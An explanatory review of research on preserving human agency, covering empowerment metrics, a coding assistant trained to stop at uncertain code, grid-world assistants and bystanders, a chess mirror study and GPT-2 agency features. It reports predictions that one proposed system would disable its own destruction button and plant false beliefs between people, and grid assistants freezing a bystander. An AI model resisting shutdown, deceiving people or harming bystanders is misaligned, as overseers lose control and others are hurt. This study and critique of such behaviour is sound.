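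Menus that are too long then lose value, because people make more mistakes with them. If someone is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any one of the others, the ideal menu has 19 options and is worth about 2.4 bits. A menu of 100 is worth only 1.5 bits, compared with 6.6 by Klyubin's measure.

This handles overload better than harm. Heitzig and Potham deliberately give all possible goals equal weight, so a million new ways to suffer would still raise the score if the person could reliably carry them out. Their system would hold back a dangerous tool only if it predicted that using the tool would later reduce the person's power. They mention that the weights could come from a changing estimate of what people want, which would bring their measure close to V. The two approaches complement each other well, since probabilities discount options nobody wants and success rates discount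 those nobody can use. V can even handle the gambler, because a nearby casino makes the goal of staying away from casinos harder to achieve. But a helper that estimates what people want can again raise its score by changing what they want.

Heitzig and Potham predict that their system would behave in some welcome ways, such as asking for confirmation before irreversible steps and binding itself to follow instructions. It would usually let people pause it, but it would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because people would lose its help for good. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them coordinate. Many people would regard disabling the button or creating false beliefs as a loss of control, yet the system would do these things only when they raised its measure of human power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human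 Power* (2025), on the same approach, includes a learning experiment on a grid, lists similar side effects and calls for tests with real people.

### From grid games to AI assistants

By 2025, Ellis and colleagues had applied the idea to language models, training coding assistants with a method they call Empower. They took finished programs, cut each one at a random point, and used a language model to estimate how predictable the next stretch of code was. The assistant learned to write the longest stretch that was still predictable enough, then stop. Writing predictable code gives a programmer little influence over how the program turns out, so the assistant may as well do it. Where the code becomes unpredictable, there is more likely to be a decision that the programmer should make.

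In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they preferred the Empower assistant to an untrained version of the same model with a cap on the length of its suggestions. Empower made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. Programmers accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's. When a second language model simulated the programmer, Empower raised the share of problems solved by an average of 192% over a more conventionally trained assistant.

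The problems were typical of programming competitions, and each person spent only 15 minutes with each assistant, so the study can't show whether programmers would keep more control, or more skill, over months of use. Mitelut and colleagues also distrust evidence based on what people enjoy using. But Ellis and colleagues found a use for prediction that the 2023 argument overlooked, since Empower relies on it to decide when the machine should stop.

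There is growing evidence that such methods are needed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants, found that severe disempowerment was rare, but that thousands of potentially disempowering interactions occur every day. It suggests training assistants on users' long-term outcomes rather than their immediate satisfaction.

An assistant that empowers its user can take power away from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5×5 grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They generated 100 layouts for each level of ability, and the table gives the share in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

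| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants had a reason to harm the bystander. In one layout the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was because the user's goal never appeared there. The largest gap came when assistants could freeze the bystander. Assistants that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user, probably because its movements got in the way. Assistants that maximised empowerment expected the bystander to move at random, so they had less reason to stop it.

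Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's, in 106 layouts where rewarding it only for the user's had disempowered the bystander. The new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. They gave both people equal weight and acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to favour. Heitzig and Potham favour whoever has the least power. At one setting of their measure, if four people each have two options, no gain for three of them can make up for leaving the fourth with only one.

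## Entries on recommender systems, language models and the meaning of agency

The helpers in those grid games could protect a person's options only because someone had already decided how to count those options. Two other entries dealt with measurement itself. *In the Mirror* proposed using chess players to test whether people become more predictable when a machine keeps adapting to them. *Discovering Agency Features as Latent Space Directions in LLMs via SVD* searched a small language model for signs that it recognises agents.

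### Chess players against copies of themselves

Recommender systems choose which videos, songs, products or posts to show each user, usually based on that user's past choices. *In the Mirror* describes the result as a feedback loop. People's initial preferences come partly from their culture and biases and partly from the pull of sensational material. To keep people engaged, the system shows them more of what they already chose. This strengthens their preferences and makes them more selective, and the system then learns from an even narrower set of choices.

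Mitelut and colleagues had simulated a similar loop with artificial agents, but this team wanted to look for it in real people. They had little direct evidence to start from. They cite a study in which researchers paid people to stay off certain apps, including social media, and found a long-term drop in use. This suggests that app use is partly habit, but it doesn't show that recommendations narrow anyone's tastes. The team acknowledges that researchers still need to establish how the content people see, the content they engage with and their beliefs affect one another.

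Chess is easier to study because computers can record and evaluate every move. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had already trained models on games from the website Lichess, each to predict one player's moves. The models predicted a player's blunders as well as their good moves, and could identify with 98% accuracy who had played a set of games. The team called such a model a mirror. In their proposed study, each volunteer would play repeatedly against their own mirror, and the researchers would periodically update it with the new games.

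The team expected this to reinforce the player's bad habits. That is plausible, since an opponent with the same blind spots as you will often fail to punish your mistakes. They proposed several measurements, to be compared before and after the training period:

- the player's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength
- the number of blunders, meaning moves that cut the estimated chance of winning by more than 10%
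- the average loss per game compared with perfect play, in hundredths of a pawn
- the variety of the player's moves and openings
- how confidently the mirror predicts the player's next move.

The team suggested measuring variety of moves with variance or entropy, which is high when someone spreads their choices evenly and low when they nearly always choose the same thing. A player who uses four openings equally often has an entropy of 2 bits. If they later use one of them 85% of the time and the others 5% each, the entropy falls to about 0.85 bits.

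Whether that is a loss of agency depends on why it happened, because a player who drops three bad openings has learned something. The team would therefore look at variety and quality together, and a player whose play became narrower and worse would support their hypothesis. But they don't discuss what to conclude about a player whose play became narrower and better. That case matters more for Mitelut's argument, because it is what happened to the agent in the simulation.

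As a simple extra test, the researchers could ask players after the training to use the openings they had abandoned. This would separate players who had changed their preferences but could still choose otherwise from those who could no longer play the openings well and had therefore lost a real option.

The design also lacks a comparison group. Anyone may settle into a routine after hundreds of games against any single opponent. If half the volunteers played against someone else's mirror, the researchers could separate the effect of facing a copy of oneself from the effect of practice. The measure of the mirror's confidence has a similar problem, since a model that receives more of a player's games will probably predict that player better even if the player hasn't changed. The team planned to keep the original model as a baseline, and using it for both predictions would solve this.

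Even a clear result would tell us only a little about recommender systems. The team points out that players choose to face the mirror and know that it plays to win, whereas most people don't choose the algorithm behind their feed or know what it optimizes for. There is also no agreed way to score a news article as a blunder. The mirror doesn't recommend anything, so a training program that picked puzzles or openings for players based on their past games would be a closer match.

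The study also raised an ethical problem, because success would mean making people worse at a game they cared about. The team planned to explain the expected effects to volunteers in advance and let them withdraw, but left how to repair any damage to later research. They hoped to run the experiment in the following months.

### Looking for agents inside GPT-2

The language model entry examined Mitelut and colleagues' question of how neural networks represent other agents. It defined agency as "a capacity (for an entity) to affect the environment" and listed four kinds of related concepts: agents themselves, such as names and occupations; emotions and other states; points of view; and goals, such as survival or power. The entry searched only for agents, because a single word such as "doctor" or "dog" can name one, while the other concepts usually take a longer description. This made the search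 manageable but left out goals, which matter most to Mitelut's idea of agency.

The method relies on singular value decomposition, or SVD. A neural network stores much of what it has learned in matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. SVD splits a matrix M into a sum of simple parts:

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part picks out one pattern in the input (v), multiplies it by a strength (s), and writes a pattern to the output (u). These patterns are called directions. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3) but leaves (1, −1) unchanged. It therefore has one direction of strength 3, in which the two numbers rise together, and one of strength 1, in which one rises as the other falls. Every other input is a mixture of these two directions.

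Language models also represent words as lists of numbers, so a researcher can find the words that best match any direction. Millidge and Black did this in 2022 and found that the words often shared a theme, such as animals. The team behind the entry adapted their method to GPT-2 Medium, a model with 24 layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a multilayer perceptron, which then processes each word separately. The team studied the matrix that each perceptron first applies to its input.

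They took 30 directions from each layer, 720 in all, and listed the 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) that best matched each one. GPT-4 then judged which tokens named living beings, used here as a stand-in for agents. A direction counted if at least 30% of its tokens, meaning five of the 15, named living beings. They also included some directions below that threshold whose lists looked to them to be about agency.

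To save money, the authors considered only directions in which GPT-3 had already found a theme during the 2022 study. That left 618 of the 720 (85.8%), of which 78 (12.6%) matched agents. The GPT-4 calls cost $23.28, including about $4.90 for the final run. The authors had decided to take part on 22 September, two days before the deadline.

One of the clearest matches was a direction in layer 3. Its tokens included "philosopher", "writer", "builder", "strategist" and "theorist", as well as "agenda", "Wars" and the fragment "jugg". GPT-3 described most of the words as names for someone who creates something, which seems fair.

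The authors read more into some of the other lists. One from layer 13 contained "bully", "fighting", "humiliated" and "terror", and they suggested that the model may understand that bullies cause terror. They added that they had no evidence of causation, and the lists couldn't provide any. "The bully frightened the boy" and "the boy frightened the bully" contain the same words but have different agents. A model has to tell those sentences apart to recognise agency, and a list of words on the same topic can't show whether it does.

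Much simpler methods also produce such lists. In latent semantic analysis, an older technique for searching documents, researchers count how often each word appears in each document and apply SVD to the table of counts. This also gives recognisable topics, although a table of counts doesn't understand anything. "Bullies" and "terror" may appear together in GPT-2 only because they appear together in its training text.

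The number 78 is also uncertain. When Millidge and Black labelled directions by hand, they required about 70–80% of the tokens to fit a theme, more than twice the entry's threshold. The team warned that GPT-4 had probably missed some themes and found others that weren't there, but they did not check a sample to find out how many. The older labels were unreliable too. GPT-3 labelled one list as mostly about numbers when only three of its 15 tokens, "millions", "billions" and "trillions", were numbers. The others included "neighbors", "protesters" and "skeptics".

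It is also unclear whether 12.6% is high. Random lists of 15 tokens would pass the threshold about 1% of the time if one token in ten named a living being, and about 16% of the time if one in five did. The true share is probably low enough for the result to beat chance, but this would show only that GPT-2 groups related words. A better test would be to run the same search for places, food or tools. If those matched about as many directions, the result would not be specific to agents.

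The best defence of the entry is that it studied the model's own weights, which affect what the model does. Millidge and Black had shown that removing a direction associated with fire made the model less likely to produce the word "fire" where it was the right word. But removing one direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, because the same processing seemed to happen in many places. The entry suggested similar edits as future work. If removing an "agent" direction made GPT-2 worse at telling who had frightened whom, without affecting its other abilities, that would be much stronger evidence than a list.

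They also started to examine the attention heads but ran out of time. They had ruled out labelling the heads with GPT-4 because they thought the 11,520 calls would be too expensive, although at the price of the final run the calls would probably have cost less than $100.

No results from the chess study or the work on attention heads seem to have appeared. Neither report lists its authors, so it is unclear whether any of them later did related work, such as the HumanAgencyBench tests of language models.

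### Whether agency is one thing

The two teams used "agency" to mean very different things. The chess team looked for it in the variety and quality of a person's choices. The language model team first defined it as the capacity to affect the environment, which a machine can have, but then switched to a definition based on living beings, which includes plants and excludes machines. As a result, GPT-4 didn't count "machines" as agents in a list about defenders and operatives.

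Perhaps no single definition of agency would cover everything researchers want from the word. The LessWrong post *agency is not a natural kind* argues against treating agency as a category that exists in nature regardless of how people describe things. Gold is a natural kind because every piece of it has the same atomic structure, whereas a weed is just a plant that somebody doesn't want. The post criticizes the loose way people in AI safety use "agency" to mean pursuing goals together with something like planning or coherence.

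If agency is not a natural kind like gold but a looser category like weeds, a search for it inside a neural network may fail because there is no single thing to find. Different measures could also disagree without any of them being wrong. One commenter replied that evolution and reinforcement learning make agency a fairly natural concept, even if it isn't a natural kind. The author accepted that the problem would probably go away if people said exactly what they meant by agency and where that meaning applied.

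That concession is compatible with Mitelut's project. Health probably isn't a natural kind either, but doctors can still measure blood pressure and notice when a patient can no longer walk. Researchers could likewise track whether people can still change jobs, replace a government or play a different opening. But they would have to give up on representing all of these with one number, as Mitelut and colleagues' formula for total agency is meant to do.

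The organisers had asked participants to compare agency with truth and intent as standards for a safe AI system, which neither of these entries did. *Position* argues that a truthful system aligned only to human intent is not good enough. Truth could fall short because a system can influence people without saying anything false. A chess program, for example, could steer a player towards an opening by showing them the games in which it won. If the player then asked for more of that opening, the program would be following their intent by providing it, even though it had influenced that intent.

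But a program that tried to preserve the player's agency would have to decide which kinds of influence were acceptable. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a more general critique, argues that nobody has found a principled way to do this. People's goals are partly unsettled and open to influence, so advice is very hard to distinguish from manipulation. The critique covers systems meant to increase people's agency as well as those meant to be helpful or obedient. A good coach may also talk a player out of a favourite opening, and the coach and the program could have exactly the same effect on the chess team's measure of variety.

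One possible reply is that a rule doesn't need to settle every case to be useful. Courts deal with fraud even though the line between fraud and salesmanship is blurred, and a designer doesn't need a complete theory of manipulation to forbid lying, hiding relevant facts and exploiting addiction. Such a ban would cover the program that hid the lost games, but not one that showed players every game, answered every question honestly, and was so persuasive that they all ended up playing the same way.

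A designer could also ask whether people would approve of the influence if they saw how it worked. The coach would probably pass this test, and the program with the hidden games would probably fail. But a sufficiently persuasive system could change what people approve of, so the designer would have to ask them before the system had much influence over them, or ask people it had never advised.
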